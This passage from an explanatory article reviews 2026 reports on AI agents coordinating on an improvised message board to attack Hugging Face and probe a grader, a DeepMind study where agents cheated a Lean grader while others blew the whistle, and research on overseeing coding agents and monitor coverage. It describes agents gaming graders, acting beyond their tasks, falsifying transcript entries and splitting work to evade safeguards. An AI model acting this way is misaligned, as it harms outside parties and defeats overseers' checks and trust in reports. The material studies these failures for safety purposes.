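OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files.

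Much of the trouble began with tasks that had no legitimate solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without breaking into anything. They did not submit the strings because they believed a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI's grader did not check transcripts, so submitting the strings would have worked. Hundreds of agents instead looked for ways to fool the check they expected, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

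OpenAI emphasizes the agents' search for solutions to their tasks more. The two accounts are compatible, because most agents had both motives. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The grader was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. An AI model assigned these labels, and METR didn't have time to check them carefully. On either account, the agents wanted to pass a test, so a group of agents can do serious damage without hostility towards its victim.

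The situation also resembles Shi, Zhang and Yang's reviewing game, in which agents faced a rule that nobody could follow and had no legitimate way to report the problem. Crediting agents for honestly reporting that a task is impossible, as Gans and Holden's model suggests, might have removed much of the reason to cheat.

### Helping without a bargain

In the economic model of exchanged favours, an agent helps its partner because it expects help later. METR found few explicit trades on the board, and didn't notice agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. Many agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own task. Some agents about to run out of budget ran experiments that could ruin their own attempt, so that others could learn from the result.

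An agent that is about to shut down has a discount factor close to zero, so the model predicts that it won't help. Some of these agents had little to lose, because they thought the grader would disqualify them anyway. Training may explain the rest. OpenAI trains its models to collaborate through an official tool, and found that training had also reinforced the use of improvised channels. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack also ran on the same AI model. If agents help each other out of habit, measures that make future favours less valuable, such as rotating partners, will do little to stop them.

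### Vetoes among the attackers

The agents developed their own rules for managing shared tools, with owners, holds and vetoes. These were stated rules, since nothing forced an agent to follow them, and METR describes cases in which they worked and others in which they didn't:

- One agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, using an account that wasn't its own. It asked the group for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed.
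- One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Nobody did, so it went ahead.
- The agent that owned a shared file stopped responding. A teammate announced a countdown, waited and took over, and the owner later thanked it.

In the second case, the veto was only nominal, because the step would go ahead by default and nobody could have reviewed it in time. In the third, a timeout prevented a possible deadlock. Elsewhere, agents ignored holds or overwrote each other's work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began publishing keys that let others verify who had sent a message.

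These rules mostly protected the group's project from accidents and did little to protect outsiders from the group. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the board joined the attack. Many recognised that this was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". At least one agent refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. They saw no way to do it, thought it wasn't their job, or reported the problem to the other agents instead.

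Agents also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the examples METR found were small tests. Complete records make AI agents easier to monitor than people only if the agents can't alter those records.

### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI set the period for the investigation, agreed the questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the published version. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the period was short, at about a week. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that a neutral investigator should have the kind of access and editorial independence given to the US agency that investigates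 transport accidents.

Another limitation is that the three investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the smaller of the two groups in the attack. They couldn't read the transcripts themselves because these often ran to millions of tokens. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case didn't make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed no outright lies, but weren't confident that they would have caught them. The payment company would have the same problem if it asked a copy of B to find out why B had approved a bad transfer.

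The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to cover both.

### Cheaters and whistleblowers in one group

In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues gave 100 DeepMind agents a public board, private messages and a shared library, so the agents didn't have to improvise a way to communicate. The agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, the proof-checking language that Bollig and colleagues used. The prompt included a warning that the grader would detect any attempt to bypass it and give no credit.

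After about an hour, the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes how one agent then found a weakness in the grader that let it change a statement's meaning to make it trivial to prove. The library automatically published every accepted submission, so other agents could copy the method. They "solved" the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes.

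Every step of the proof was valid, but the steps proved the wrong statement, so checking each one wasn't enough. The payment company's software could fail similarly if it verified that B had approved a transfer but not that C was sending the same one.

The agents responded in four ways:

| Group | Share | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiters | 9% | Cheated |
| Converts | 5% | Followed the rule at first, then cheated |
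| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed |

Of the 38 agents that noticed the cheating, 14 (37%) joined in and 24 resisted it. Agents don't always need an example to copy. In one experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, each network of 256 agents had a single planted cheater, and some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had.

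The agents that turned to cheating did so after seeing others cheat without penalty. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* quotes one that decided the warning in its prompt "now appears to be a bluff". The scoring added pressure because each problem went permanently to the first agent with an accepted proof, so agents that stayed honest had fewer and fewer problems left to claim. A rule can therefore stop deterring agents during a run even if its wording doesn't change.

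### What the complaints changed

The whistleblowers checked suspicious proofs, warned their peers, proposed repairs to the grader and sent complaints to the organisers. Some stopped working in protest. None of this stopped the cheating during the run. Nobody read the complaints until the researchers did so afterwards, and the agents had no power to remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise a cheater. tbreak quotes the researchers' conclusion that this was "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity".

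Paglieri and colleagues recommend keeping communication open but monitoring it. The library spread the cheat, but it also let honest agents discover the fraud. According to The Indian Express, they argue that agents without a legitimate channel will build a hidden one, which is what OpenAI's agents did. They also recommend rules that the agents help to choose, and graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated violations. Both ideas come from Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared resources. Sanctions of this kind have some experimental support. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' simulated market, a system of warnings, fines and suspensions reduced collusion.

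The comparison with OpenAI's agents raises a difficulty for the argument about open channels:

| | OpenAI's test | DeepMind's study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Channel | Improvised by the agents | Provided by the researchers |
| Agents using it | About 1,200 | 100 |
| Broke the rules together | About 700 attacked Hugging Face | 14 cheated |
| Complained to humans | None | Some of the 24 whistleblowers |

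The agents on OpenAI's improvised board could also see what the others were doing, yet very few objected, so visibility to other agents may not be enough. DeepMind's agents believed that they could contact the organisers, whereas some of OpenAI's agents thought that there was nobody to tell. But the two groups also ran on different models and had different tasks, so the reporting channel may not explain the difference. A better test would give identical groups the same opportunity to cheat, but give only some of them a complaints channel that somebody reads.

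Giving the whistleblowers power would create other problems. If freezing the library had required a majority of all 100 agents, the 24 whistleblowers would have needed to persuade another 27 within minutes. If any ten agents could have frozen it, the 14 cheaters could have used that power against honest rivals. A safer rule might let agents stop a fraud without letting them punish anyone. Any agent could send a suspicious proof to a stricter checker, which would reopen the problem if the proof failed.

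The detailed figures come from a single run. The Next Web and tbreak both report that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but neither says how many runs there were or how much the shares varied. The 100 agents were also copies of one model and read each other's messages, so they provide much less evidence than 100 independent agents would.

### Hazards in the oversight of coding agents

In June 2026, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues examined how AI laboratories oversee the coding agents they use internally. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies methods that engineers developed for industries such as aviation, where accidents can happen even if every component works. The researchers couldn't inspect a real laboratory, so they modelled a generic one on published safety frameworks, laws and research.

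They found that the public documents describe access controls, sandboxes and monitoring in some detail, but are vaguer about who is in charge. The documents don't name anyone responsible for pausing or restricting an agent, or for reporting incidents. One role has the authority to expand a deployment, but no role has matching authority to cut it back.

**Small exceptions can add up to a large risk.** Reviewers check each change separately, so they may not notice how much the changes have weakened the rules overall. Suppose the payment company exempts 100 suppliers from review, one at a time, and each exemption has an independent 0.5% chance of opening a route for fraud. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

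**Safeguards can lag behind the model.** The payment company could upgrade A in an afternoon while still relying on a monitor it had tested only on the old version. Monitors can also react too slowly. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough for agents that act quickly, and the cheating in DeepMind's study was over in 27 minutes.

**Reviewers can lose their independence.** Carlucci and colleagues argue that ordinary variation in daily work can gradually erode the independence of safeguards. For example, a reviewer under time pressure may start to rely on the agent's own account of its changes, as B did when it began working from A's summaries. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a related problem in a real project, where the clearest failures involved things the operator couldn't observe directly, such as backups and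 gaps in monitoring. Extra AI reviewers and monitors helped, but the operator couldn't assume their reports were true.

The Oxford and SaferAI analysis identifies hazards but does not count failures. A role missing from public documents may well exist inside a company, and Carlucci and colleagues note that other analysts could find different hazards in the same material. The decision on 27 June to let OpenAI's test continue resembles a case of the unclear authority to pause that the analysis describes, but the analysis lists about 50 gaps and inconsistencies, so almost any incident would resemble at least one.

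### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

A detailed case report can show that a failure happens and trace its causes. OpenAI's incident shows that agents can coordinate across sandboxes. Unsolved tasks were concentrated on the board, so impossible tasks probably contributed.

It is much harder to learn how often this happens. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of them. But many of the others may never have found the board, so the 6% figure doesn't show how many would have refused to join. The agents also influenced each other, so the 700 attackers are closer to one event than to 700 separate ones. METR mostly studied transcripts of agents that had used the board, and nobody publishes a similar investigation of a test in which nothing went wrong.

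Other incidents suggest that this one wasn't unique. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts on a German message board by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were working on a web-retrieval task. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson) discusses a hacking group that split its campaign among several agents to get past safeguards. Dividing work can make oversight harder, because an agent that sees only a harmless-looking part may not recognise the purpose of the whole.

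Estimating a rate would also require knowing how much of the agents' activity was checked. Developers don't disclose what share of their internal agents' activity they monitor, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes that outside evaluators test the monitors and check whether agents can avoid them. Suppose a developer reports three incidents and its monitors miss nothing in the activity they cover. The true number is probably around 15 if they cover a random 20% of activity, and three or four if they cover a random 90%.
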